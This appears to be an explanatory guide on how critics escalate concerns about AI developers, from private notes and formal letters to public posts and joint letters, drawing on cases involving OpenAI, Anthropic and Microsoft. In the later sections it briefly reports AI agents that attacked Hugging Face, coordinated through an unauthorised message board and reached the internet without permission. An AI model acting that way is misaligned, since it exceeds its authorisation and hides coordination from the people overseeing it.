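# Escalation ladders from private concern to public criticism of AI developers

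## The steps between a private concern and public criticism

An escalation ladder is a planned series of steps for putting pressure on an organisation, in this case an AI developer (a company that builds AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind). Each step is more public or more damaging to the developer than the last, and a rule determines when to move to the next. A critic, who may be a person or a group, might want a developer to publish a test result it promised or to drop a contract. The critic starts by raising the matter privately with someone inside the company, when a mistake is still easy to correct, and goes further only if the answer is bad or never comes. Some people doubt that starting privately is wise, because it gives the developer time to prepare a defence as well as time to fix the problem.

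The ladder has four steps. The first is a private note, an informal message to someone on the developer's staff. The second is a formal letter, which is signed and dated but not made public. It is addressed to people with authority over the matter and includes a specific request and a deadline for replying. The third is a public post, which is anything the critic publishes in their own name, from a social media thread to a magazine essay. The fourth is a joint letter, a public letter with many signatories.

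| Step | Who sees the message | What it costs the critic | What it costs the developer | Can the critic undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private note | One staff member or team, and anyone they forward it to | An hour's work; an employee also shows colleagues where they stand | Time to read and answer | Almost entirely: the critic can drop the matter, though the reader may remember it |
| Formal letter | Executives, a board or an oversight committee, probably lawyers | Days of work, some goodwill, and a signed record in the company's files | Senior attention, and a dated record that the company knew of the problem | In part: the critic can withdraw the request, but the letter stays on file |
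| Public post | Anyone, including journalists, regulators, rivals and the developer's own staff | Access, job prospects, sometimes legal bills; the critic can no longer offer silence | Reputation, and trust among staff and recruits | No: the critic can correct or update it, but copies remain |
| Joint letter | The same public, usually more of it | Weeks of recruiting signatories and haggling over wording; the signatories share the risk | All the costs of a post, and less room to dismiss the complaint as one person's grievance | No: a signatory can withdraw a name, but nobody can recall the letter |

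The last column matters most for someone planning a sequence. Until the post goes up, the two sides can settle the matter privately. Afterwards, the critic can still ask for the same change but has less to offer in return.

If Rob Wiblin is right in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the public steps harm a developer largely through their effect on its own staff. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks companies fear their staff will conclude they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He also thinks many people in the companies want to do the right thing. On that view, employees are the most important readers of public criticism, and a post they consider unfair does the developer little harm.

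Whether a message is private or public depends on who can read it, regardless of whom it addresses. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, they addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to three of the company's oversight bodies. They also published it, so it counts as a public post, even though it has the addressees and specific requests of a formal letter. An anonymous leak is not a step, because the developer cannot tell whom to answer or what would satisfy them. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays an account by the news site Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, of researchers at the two companies who want a pause in training more powerful models. The article tells readers that there is dissent, but no one has given management a signed and dated request.

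The steps in the table become more public and more damaging to the developer, but not always more dangerous for the critic. An employee may be safer signing a petition with hundreds of others than writing a post alone. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of the Pacing the Frontier petition, which asked the US government to pace AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post in which Wang put the total number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading developers. Support from senior staff can help too. When employees of large AI companies urged the government to be more cautious in July 2026, vice presidents at Meta and Google supported them, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). Such appeals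 are addressed to a government, so they put only indirect pressure on any one developer.

### Where the idea comes from

The metaphor of an escalation ladder comes from nuclear strategy. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn described 44 rungs from crisis to all-out war, with decisions to make at each one. Prospect explains that he wanted to discredit the idea of escalation as an unstoppable rush to disaster. In a passage that the Hudson Institute reprints, Kahn calls the ladder "a convenient list of the many options" and adds that no path through it is inevitable.

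In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book and a later article, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", which means leaving a group, from "voice", which means trying to change it by speaking up (summarised in Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*). He generally assumed that exit required no sacrifice unless loyalty held a person back, whereas voice took time, effort and perhaps money. Every step of the ladder is a form of voice, but an employee can also combine voice with exit. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, did so in October 2026 when he quit and published an essay in The Atlantic.

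### Who the critics are

Employees can take all four steps and get the most out of the first, because they know which colleague makes the decision. They also have the most to lose, including their salary, working relationships and the access that let them see the problem. Outsiders often struggle to establish why someone lost a job. OpenAI said that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had broken its policies on sensitive information and that their dismissal had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Korbak believes his own dismissal was connected to raising such concerns.

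Former employees no longer risk losing their salary, but they may still be bound by confidentiality terms, own shares in the company, or hope to work elsewhere in a small industry. They can still send formal letters and post publicly, but a quick private note works only while friends inside the company still answer. They can also act together with current employees. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers* (Burga, 2024) reported on a joint letter by current and former staff of the two companies.

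Outside evaluators are organisations that a developer allows to test its models or examine an incident. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, after an OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI let staff from the safety nonprofit METR and a contractor from Redwood Research work from its offices for six days. METR then published a report based on what it had been able to see. Evaluators raise concerns privately with the developer as part of their daily work, and make them public by publishing a report. They can lose their access, and with it the evidence for any later concern. Korbak and colleagues, whom OpenAI had dismissed, feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what auditors may examine. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts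 with outside assessors.

Independent researchers work on what anyone can observe from outside. They too can take every step, but a private note from a stranger is easy to ignore, so they may have to find a sympathetic reader inside the company before they can use the first one. Few have signed anything that binds them to silence, but they may later miss out on a job or lose a funder's interest, and it is hard to prove that their criticism was the reason. Well-established academics can withstand most of these losses, which may help explain who signs the harshest letters. In November 2026, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, called Anthropic reckless in a joint statement on the eve of its stock market debut, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

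Campaign groups exist to apply pressure, and they ordinarily do so through formal letters, posts and joint letters. Private notes suit them least, because the recipient will assume that publication comes next. The groups risk legal and financial trouble. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI subpoenaed two such groups, Encode and The Midas Project, and demanded The Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Jason Kwon of OpenAI said that the Encode subpoena concerned evidence for the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk and possible ties to competitors. Even if that explanation is complete, a small organisation that is subpoenaed still has to find a lawyer and search its files.

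### Three decisions to make beforehand

For the four steps to form an escalation ladder, the critic also has to decide when to move from one to the next, how long to wait, and what to say about publicity, preferably before sending the first note.

The trigger is the event or reply that moves the critic to the next step. A flat refusal is easy to recognize as a trigger, but more often the critic gets a friendly answer with no commitment, has a meeting that ends without a decision, or finds that the developer has already gone ahead with the release. A critic who has not decided in advance which of these count may end up deciding while angry or flattered by the attention.

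The person raising the concern also sets a deadline, after which they treat silence as an answer. The developer needs enough time to find the right person, check the claim and get approval for a reply. But the deadline has to come before the harm would occur, so a concern about a model due for release next week cannot wait a month.

Finally, the critic has to decide whether to say nothing about publication, mention it as a possibility or give a date. A stated intention to publish can strengthen a request if the developer believes it, but it can also turn a sympathetic reader into an opponent. The developer also needs reason to believe that the critic will hold back once it agrees. Settling takes both parties, although the critic can escalate alone. Kahn thought the same was usually true of de-escalation between states.

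### Why the visible cases mislead

Known cases over-represent the failures of private pressure, because a critic whose private attempts fail may go public and describe them. If the pressure works, the developer changes something and the critic has no reason to publish, so there is usually no public record.

Korbak, for example, wrote after his dismissal that he had spent months raising concerns inside OpenAI about the loss of its ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). If he had won the argument and kept his job, outsiders might never have known he raised them.

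Cases that stay private include failures as well as successes, because a critic who sends one note, hears nothing and gives up leaves no trace. Nobody has published a count of private requests to AI developers, so their success rate can't be calculated.

Shareholder engagement, in which investors press companies they partly own, offers rare evidence about the private steps. *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations* uses the private correspondence between TIAA-CREF, a large American pension fund, and 45 companies that it contacted about governance between 1992 and 1996. The fund reached agreement more than 95 per cent of the time, and in more than 70 per cent of cases it did so without a shareholder vote, so a count of votes alone would have missed most of its successes. At least 87 per cent of the companies then took steps to comply.

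Counts that start with public filings in the same field give a different impression. Members of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of investors, filed 436 shareholder proposals in the 2026 season, according to ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change 2026* (2026). They withdrew 58, about 13 per cent, after reaching agreement with the company; 256 went to a vote, and companies unilaterally excluded 97. ICCR treats filing a proposal as a way to escalate when dialogue stalls, and says that most progress comes from dialogue, so the 13 per cent describes cases in which talking had often already failed. The gap between 13 and 95 per cent shows how much an estimate can depend on the stage at which counting begins, though it does not measure the bias, because the investors, decades and requests also differ.

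A critic of an AI developer also cannot expect anything close to TIAA-CREF's success rate of 95 per cent. TIAA-CREF owned shares, could force a vote, and chose both its targets and its requests.

Successful public pressure, by contrast, is easy to see. Wiblin calls the track record of people who hold AI companies to account "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort involved. In one of his examples, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal AI bill, then said after fierce criticism online that it would rewrite the part overriding state laws. Wiblin doubts that the new version will let states halt a dangerous training run. If an employee's private objection had led to the same rewrite a month earlier, probably nobody would have cited it as a success. Comparisons based on known cases therefore tend to favour public criticism.

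With so few cases from AI itself, four older practices have to supply much of the evidence, and each is useful for something different.

- Coordinated disclosure is the software security practice of reporting a flaw to the maker first and publishing it later. It can show how deadlines work, and because publication usually follows a successful fix as well as a failed one, the successes stay on record. A software flaw has a patch that both sides want, however, and an objection to the pace of AI development does not.
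- Shareholder engagement can show how often private requests succeed and when investors give up on them. The comparison is closest for critics who own shares, and weak for everyone else.
- Corporate campaigns, in which advocacy groups press companies over matters such as animal welfare or working conditions, can show what publicity does to a company and whether it keeps its promises afterwards. Many of the targets sell to consumers who can easily buy from someone else. An AI developer may worry more about its engineers.
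- Whistleblowing law can show which disclosures the law protects, and to whom an employee may safely make them. It has little to offer on whether speaking up changes a company's conduct, and it often turns on a breach of law, while much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal.

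## Writing the private note and the formal letter

The critic first has to decide whether to start in private. The best reason to do so is that outsiders often get things wrong. This is less of a risk with a published policy, which everyone can read, than with the way a company tested a model, where the critic is guessing at some of the facts and one email may supply them. A private approach also lets the developer change course without losing face, because nobody outside knows that anyone asked. The critic also keeps their access to the developer, which an evaluator or employee will want when they have another concern.

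The disadvantages of a private exchange fall mostly on people outside it. While emails go back and forth, users, regulators and most of the developer's staff don't know that anyone has found a problem, and the company may release the model. The developer may also reply with information it regards as confidential, and a critic who accepts it on those terms may later be unable to publish what they had already planned to say.

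### The argument over showing drafts

Members of the effective altruism movement have argued at length about whether critics should show a finished post to the organisation it criticises before publishing. Jeff Kaufman's *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023) recommends doing so unless the matter is urgent. An organisation that gets no warning must either drop its other work to reply at once, perhaps over a weekend, or reply late, when many readers have already lowered their opinion of it and moved on. Kaufman's example was a post about a climate grant by the charity Founders Pledge, which read like a corruption exposé. He thinks that without a fast reply many readers would have reached conclusions that the post's author agreed were wrong. He doesn't ask critics to change their posts in response to the organisation's comments.

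Lizka Vaintrob's *Productive criticism*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns the idea into a guide with template emails. She wants only a soft norm and says the Forum's moderators will not ban anyone for ignoring it.

Kaufman's post drew strong objections on LessWrong, a related forum. One commenter pointed out that people with the most serious complaints are often afraid of retaliation, and afraid even to say so. If they have to contact the organisation first, some will say nothing. The same commenter argued that readers can take an absence of criticism as a good sign only if criticism is easy to publish, so a norm that suppresses some of it makes every organisation's reputation less informative. Another held that a critic owes the target only honesty and accuracy, because any consideration for its interests can lead the critic to stay silent. A third asked whether people who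 write praise should have to show it to the organisation's biggest critics. Kaufman liked that idea but couldn't see how to make it work.

Kaufman concedes that the community will lose a few good posts because of his norm, and Vaintrob considers this the strongest argument against having one. The burden of following the norm can be small, though. A forum writer who posts as Elizabeth had been wary of it, and kept count when she published a piece that mentioned many people and organisations. She made 14 approaches and had 10 replies by the start of the next day, more than half of them within a few hours. She thought the replies came quickly partly because nobody had more than a few paragraphs to check.

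A critic can't expect the same from an AI developer, where a reply may have to pass through lawyers and a press office. When a commenter asked Kaufman whether he would have to consult Amazon before complaining about it, Kaufman replied that he was proposing previews only for community members and the community's own organisations, which share a cooperative relationship. He admits that surprise gives the critic a tactical advantage. A large AI developer is much more like Amazon than like a small charity, so a critic does not owe it a preview.

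Checking the facts is still usually worth the trouble for the critic's own sake, because an error that any employee can spot will undermine the rest of the post. It also helps to ask early, in a short note before drafting. One commenter on Vaintrob's guide complained that it is very annoying to discover new facts after spending 30 hours on a finished draft.

Some concerns should go straight to the public. If harm is days away, there may be no time for a private exchange, and both Kaufman and Vaintrob exempt urgent posts. Even then, the critic can email the developer when publishing, since the developer can probably stop the harm sooner than anyone else. But if other people could exploit a flaw, the developer should hear of it first, even when time is short. Publishing a prompt that gets weapons instructions out of a model, for example, may cause the harm the critic is worried about.

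A critic can also skip the private step when the complaint rests only on public facts, such as a comparison of two published versions of a safety policy, because the developer can dispute the reasoning in public. A critic also has good reason not to give a warning if they expect the developer to use it against them by hunting for their sources or pressuring their employer. Vaintrob makes an exception for targets who might apply pressure or react with hostility, and Kaufman added a similar one after the objections on LessWrong.

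### What goes into the private note

Suppose that a developer's safety policy promises a test report with every major model. The company released a model on 1 September, and three weeks later there is still no report. A private note to someone on its policy team might read:

> Section 4 of your safety policy promises a test report with every major release. You released your new model on 1 September, and I can't find a report on the page where you put the earlier ones. I think this is a serious breach of the policy. Have I missed something? If not, will you publish the report by 20 October, with results for the biological and cyber tests that section 4 lists? If someone else decides this, please tell me who. I'd be grateful for a reply by 6 October. I may write about this publicly, using what I know now and whatever I learn elsewhere. Please don't send me anything confidential unless we have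 agreed terms first. I won't quote your reply without asking you.

The recipient should be someone who can fix the problem or knows who can. Finding that person may take some work. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the channels for reporting faults in AI systems and found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses even experienced researchers. Vaintrob's templates include a line asking whether to contact someone else. The critic should also assume that the recipient will forward the note. A commenter on Vaintrob's guide described an organisation that promised confidentiality and then, apparently by mistake, passed a draft to the person the writer had wanted to keep it from. It is safer to leave out sources' names and any details that would identify them.

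The factual claim comes next, with enough evidence for the reader to check it in a few minutes. Here that means a section number, a release date and the page where the report ought to be. The critic should keep what they saw apart from what they infer. They can write "There is no report on the page", but "you are hiding the results" is a guess about motives and may offend the reader. The critic should also say near the top how serious they think the matter is, because a busy reader may otherwise treat the note as a minor correction.

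Most first drafts of the request are too vague. A developer could agree to "Please be more transparent about safety testing", publish a blog post about its values and consider the matter closed. The note above asks for a specific document, with specified contents, by a set date, so anyone could check online on 20 October whether the developer had complied. If the company can't or won't meet such a request, it has to say so or stay silent, and either way the critic will know that it hasn't done what was asked.

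One request is usually better than five. *Corporate Campaigns*, a report on how animal advocates press food companies, compares single requests, such as an end to caged hens, with sets of requests, such as the Better Chicken Commitment. Each added request could do more good, but it also costs the company more and makes the whole harder to explain to the public and to the company's decision makers. An AI developer's staff would face the same difficulty, since the person who opens the note will have to explain it to somebody senior. A developer given a list can also grant only the easiest item and describe itself as responsive.

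The note needs a calendar date for the reply and another for the action, since "soon" can mean anything. Vaintrob suggests offering more time on request, but only up to a second fixed date. She also advises critics to limit the number of exchanges in advance. She knows of several who got drawn into long discussions after showing someone a draft, and she suspects that some people in that position never publish, which would in effect give the organisation a veto over the post.

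People who receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a reporter has gone public, or is about to, so they can decide what to deal with first. Critics sometimes leave out their publication plans for fear of sounding hostile. Among the operators of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, only Google and CERT, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether a reporter had gone public or was about to.

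### Reserving the right to publish

The note's closing lines on confidentiality have to reach the developer before it shares anything of substance. If the critic leaves them out, someone at the developer might explain on a friendly call, "just between us", that the tests went badly and a new round is under way. The critic may have already suspected this and planned to write about it, but any post that mentions bad results will now look like a breach of confidence, and it will be hard to prove that the suspicion came first. If the critic leaves the results out, they will be publishing an account they know to be incomplete. A critic who says at the outset that they reserve the right to publish, and keeps a dated record of what they knew then, can decline a confidential conversation or agree terms for it.

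It is sometimes worth agreeing to confidentiality terms, because the developer's private explanation may be a good one. The terms should be narrow and in writing. A workable agreement covers only documents the developer has marked confidential, and excludes anything the critic already knew or later learns from someone else. It ends on a fixed date, and it lets the critic say publicly that a briefing took place and whether it changed their mind. An employee can't get this freedom by adding a sentence to an email, because their contract already limits what they may disclose.

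### Soares's comments on Altman's draft

Early in 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, privately shared a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company's statement on how it would approach artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans). Among those who received it was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that such systems could kill everyone, and he left comments in the draft. After OpenAI published the statement, Soares published his comments beside the draft and final wording. This is a rare case where outsiders can compare a private criticism with what the developer did about it.

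Soares had hoped to start a discussion, and by his own account he failed. He thought Altman had cut or reworded sentences to make them compatible with more views, without engaging with the arguments enough to change Altman's mind on the main disagreements. Some of the edits do reflect Soares's objections. He had objected that progress in capabilities is far ahead of progress in safety, and the final text has a new sentence calling for a better ratio between the two. Altman also deleted a sentence about OpenAI's approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, after Soares commented that the approach "basically doesn't work unless the early systems are already very aligned". Altman may have agreed, or he may only have decided not to defend the approach in that post. Three passages on the benefits of a gradual transition, which Soares had also doubted, stayed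 in with little or no editing.

Soares guesses that he was too polite. He wrote only approval, such as "+1" or "hooray", beside nine of the 23 passages he reproduces. One of those nine is the claim that OpenAI was becoming more cautious as its systems improved. In the blunter notes he added for publication, he explains that he agreed with the sentiment but thought the company was "on track to get everyone killed", which nobody could have inferred from "+1". Vaintrob advises critics to mention something they appreciate, which is sensible as long as the disagreement comes first and the critic says how large it is. Bluntness might not have worked either, since Soares didn't expect Altman to change his mind on hearing the disagreement. He thought only that their views might move closer over time if Altman understood what they disagreed about.

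Another problem was that Soares asked for very little. In the draft, OpenAI wrote that if the balance of benefits and risks shifted, it "would significantly change our plans". Soares called this vague and said he would appreciate more detail. In the published version, OpenAI added three words, "around continuous deployment", which refers to releasing a series of increasingly capable systems. This answers the comment but doesn't specify what would make OpenAI change its plans or who would decide. OpenAI would have found it much harder to answer in three words if Soares had asked it to name one test result that would stop a release. However, Altman had invited comments on a draft, and Soares was not trying to run an escalation ladder.

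At Altman's request, Soares redacted draft text in five of the 23 passages. He says he didn't want to spread someone's private drafts across the internet just because they had shared them with him. He could publish his own comments, but some of his objections now appear without the sentence they were aimed at. A critic can guard against this by quoting public documents wherever possible and restating the disputed claim in their own words, so the message still makes sense if only their half of the exchange is published.

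### What the formal letter adds

If the note gets no useful answer, the formal letter repeats its claim and its request. The request should stay the same unless the critic has learned something that changes it, because a developer that sees the demand grow has less reason to think meeting it will settle the matter.

The formal letter differs from the private note first in who signs it and who receives it. The signatories give their names and their connection to the matter, for instance as a researcher who has tested the company's models, a customer or a shareholder. Two or three people with a clear connection are enough. The letter goes to whoever can order the change. A board can instruct the chief executive, but a safety committee may have the power to delay a release or may only give advice, so the critic should check what the company has published about the committee's powers before relying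 on it. Sending a copy to the person who received the note is courteous and usually wise, because they may be on the critic's side and will not want to hear about the letter from their boss.

The letter should then describe the earlier contact in a few neutral sentences, giving the date of the note, what the writer asked and what response came back, with the note attached. Directors may be hearing of the problem for the first time, and this lets them judge whether management had a fair chance to deal with it.

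Finally, the letter says what the signatories will do next, and when. In the example it might end:

> We wrote to your policy team on 22 September and received an acknowledgement on 2 October, but no answer. We ask the board to have the report published by 17 November. If it has not appeared by then, we will publish this letter and our correspondence with the company, except anything we have agreed to keep confidential. If it has, we will not publish them.

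"We will consider our options" would be weaker, because the board could not tell what it was choosing between. The last sentence assures the developer that the signatories will stay silent on this point if it agrees. The signatories should promise only what all of them are prepared to do. Since they are offering to publish the letter, they should write it for strangers from the start, without inside jokes, adjectives they would regret or accusations of lawbreaking that no lawyer has checked.

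### When to file a flaw report instead

If the problem is something a model does, the critic may not need to write a letter. Software companies have long had forms and procedures for coordinated disclosure, and researchers have been trying to build an equivalent for AI. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed an early version in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope stated in the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and shortcomings. In their template, the reporter gives details of the vendor, the system and themselves, describes the flaw, explains how it contradicts the model card, and provides sample inputs with the resulting outputs. The reporter should also state whether the flaw is a one-off error or a systematic one, since every model makes some mistakes.

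The vendor checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour violates the model card. If it rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues wanted the panel because, under ordinary software disclosure, a reporter the vendor turns away can only go public. The panel could also examine the vendor's confidential evidence without showing it to the reporter, which would avoid some of the trouble with private briefings. A trial at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 used such a panel to settle disputes. The main weakness is that the vendor writes the model card. Cattell and colleagues note that the card for one model from the French developer Mistral was too sparse for the process to work.

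FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026, is a single form meant to send reports to many existing channels. Such a form might be useful because the 12 reporting systems they surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields, only three accepted anonymous reports, and there was little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

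The form opens by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal submission and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact, because merely possessing or sending such evidence can be a crime. The answers to the other two determine which questions follow. A finished report has six required elements:

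- an identifier for the reporter, though contact details are optional
- the system affected
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the time

Reporters can add steps to reproduce the problem, evidence files, the policy they think the behaviour violates, and their plans for publication. In the sample report, which describes how a researcher extracted part of an OpenAI model's internal weights, the reporter intends to disclose the flaw within 30 days.

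The reporter can download the report and send it themselves, or pick recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinating bodies and public databases. The list helps when one trick works on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

The form suits behaviour that another person can reproduce or at least examine, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, a leak of private data, or answers that are consistently worse for one group of people. It doesn't suit the missing test report. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw partly as something that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy", but they mean conditions or behaviours connected with an AI system and its use, not a company's broken promise. The critic in the example also has no prompt to paste in and no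 steps to reproduce, and the engineers who sort incoming reports can't order the company to publish anything. Objections to a military contract or to the pace of development have the same problem and belong in a letter to someone who can decide.

Sometimes a critic has both kinds of problem. If they test the September model and find that it helps with biological weapons in ways the safety policy said it would refuse to, they should file a flaw report with the sample outputs straight away and write separately about the missing document. The letter can give the date of the flaw report but leave out its dangerous details, so that the signatories can publish the letter later if they have to.

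## What should trigger the next step

After sending a note or letter, a critic has to decide whether the response is good enough. The table sorts replies into seven kinds, using the example of the missing test report. The critic had asked the developer to answer by 6 October and publish the report by 20 October.

| Kind of reply | What it might look like | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing arrives | Send one reminder before the deadline, if possible to a second person, then take the next step |
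| Acknowledgement only | "Thanks for raising this. I've passed it on." | Ask who has it now; if the deadline passes without an answer, treat it as silence |
| Answer to a different question | "Safety testing is central to everything we do." | Quote the original question, ask for a yes or no, and keep the deadline |
| Promise without a date | "We'll publish it in due course." | Propose a date; if the developer won't accept it or offer a reasonable one, take the next step |
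| Partial change | The report appears without the biological results | Acknowledge it, list what is missing, and set one new date for the rest |
| Reasoned refusal | "Section 4 covers new models. This was an update to an old one." | Check the reasons before doing anything else |
| Full agreement | "It will be online by 20 October, with both sets of results." | Hold back, and look for the report on 20 October |

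Silence may only mean that the message went to the wrong place, and sending a reminder to a second person guards against this. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, Jones (2024) described reporting problems with the company's image generator. The responsible AI office's email address went to five employees, and the office issued no tracking numbers. A senior leader for the product told him that the office did not forward such reports to the product team.

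Acknowledgements and undated promises are harder to handle because they feel like progress. The critic can ask for a date. A developer that intends to publish can give one with little trouble, so a refusal is some evidence that it doesn't intend to.

### OpenAI's reply to the senators

It is easy to mistake an answer to a different question for agreement. On 22 July 2024, five US senators sent Sam Altman a letter with 12 questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices and requested answers by 13 August (Office of Sen. Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked in the third whether OpenAI would remove any contract terms that it could use to penalise employees for publicly raising concerns, for example by preventing them from selling their shares in "tender offers", organised sales that let a private company's staff turn shares into cash. If the answer was no, they wanted an explanation.

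Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July, nearly two weeks early. The company wrote that it had never cancelled anyone's vested (already earned) shares and would not do so, whatever exit agreement they had signed. But the senators had asked about selling shares, and an employee who keeps every share can still be shut out of the sales that would make them worth something. OpenAI neither made the commitment on sales nor explained why it wouldn't.

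The reply dealt with some of the senators' concerns. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise the company. The gap on share sales may have been careless, since OpenAI had little to gain from leaving employees in doubt. Either way, the critic can put the original question beside the reply and ask it again as a yes-or-no question: "Will former employees who criticise OpenAI be able to sell in every tender offer on the same terms as everyone else?" The senators still had 13 days to ask this before their own deadline.

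OpenAI's answer about computing power also didn't match the question. The senators asked whether it would honour a promise to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research. OpenAI replied that in July 2023 it had committed at least 20 per cent of the resources it "had secured", to be used over several years. Because OpenAI keeps adding computers, this could be a much smaller share of its total by the time it is used. BNN Bloomberg reported a promise of 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources, without the qualification. A critic should compare the wording of the question and the answer before thanking anyone or announcing a success.

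### When the developer does part of what was asked

In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures, including the attack on Hugging Face. According to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), both companies sent some information but neither met the request. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that the House members had asked OpenAI for internal logs by 24 August, and that the company supplied only some of the material on 31 August.

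Two days later Casar (2026) sent OpenAI a follow-up letter that critics with far less power could copy. He went through the documents the company had pointed to, listed nine matters they left unanswered, and set a new date of 15 September. For example, to show that OpenAI had not said how many times models had reached the internet without permission, he quoted a footnote that mentioned earlier activities in May and June but did not describe or count them. OpenAI could answer such a list item by item, and an outsider could check the result.

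Casar didn't say what he would do if the company missed the second date, although it had replied a week late to the first request. A member of Congress may be able to rely on the developer to imagine the consequences, but a private critic usually can't.

Some partial changes are good enough that the critic doesn't need to escalate. The critic can ask whether they would have written the original note if only the missing part had been at issue. If the developer publishes all of a test report except a minor appendix, the answer is probably no, and a public post about the appendix would use up goodwill for little gain.

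### Why a reasoned refusal is different

A refusal with reasons is the reply most likely to show that the critic is wrong. Suppose the developer answers that section 4 of its policy covers only new models, and that September's release was an update. The critic can check how the policy defines a major release and whether the company published reports on earlier updates. If the definition excludes updates, there was no breach. The critic may still think the policy should cover them, but that is a new request, which the developer has not yet refused, and it belongs in a new private note. If the company announced the September model as a major release, the reason fails, and the formal letter can quote the announcement beside the refusal.

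Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in other companies' products, ends its waiting period before publishing a flaw if the company refuses to fix it. This makes sense when other people can reproduce the flaw, because it exists whether or not the company agrees. But when a critic is concerned about an AI developer's testing or internal decisions, the developer's reasons for refusing may include facts the critic didn't have.

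The critic has spent weeks building the opposite case, so they are badly placed to judge the developer's reasons alone. An uninvolved colleague should read the exchange and say whether those reasons, if true, would remove the concern. If the developer relies on evidence it won't show, a third person whom both sides trust could examine it, as the panel would in Cattell and colleagues' scheme for AI flaws. The critic needs only one round of this review.

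If the developer's reasons don't hold up, the critic escalates and includes them, quoting the developer where the terms of the exchange allow it, because readers will hear them from the company anyway. Critics who respond to an explanation as if the company had said nothing also give companies less reason to explain themselves next time.

### Triggers that don't depend on a reply

Other events, such as an approaching release, can justify moving to the next step before the deadline. If the developer announces a new model for 1 November, a critic who had planned to wait until 17 November for evidence about its safety will be too late. The critic should bring the deadline forward and tell the developer why, since going public early without notice would break their word.

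New evidence of harm can also change the timetable. On 9 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) explains that this evidence included METR's independent assessment of 26 August. METR found that more than 1,200 AI agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

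Hawley also accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk points out that METR had not determined when the company became aware of the behaviour. Casar's letter comes closer to supporting the charge. He wrote that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July and that evaluations continued, but that doesn't establish who at the company had read the warnings or what they understood. A critic who acts on new evidence needs to check that it supports the particular accusation, especially before making it in public. OpenAI's spokesman referred Hawley and another senator to the detailed report the company had already published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley had complained that OpenAI redacted important details, so referring him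 to published material did not resolve his complaint.

A false public statement by the developer calls for a quick response. If the company tells journalists it has published a test report for every major model, a critic who knows otherwise can ask for a correction within a day or two. If none appears, the critic can publish their own, limited to what they can prove. They should first make sure the statement is false and not just vague or flattering.

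Retaliation means the developer has begun to punish someone for raising the concern, for instance by demoting an employee or cutting off an evaluator's access. Waiting for a reply then makes little sense, but an employee should talk to a lawyer before posting anything. Keeping the retaliation separate from the original concern also helps, because otherwise the developer can settle the personal grievance and leave the safety problem unfixed.

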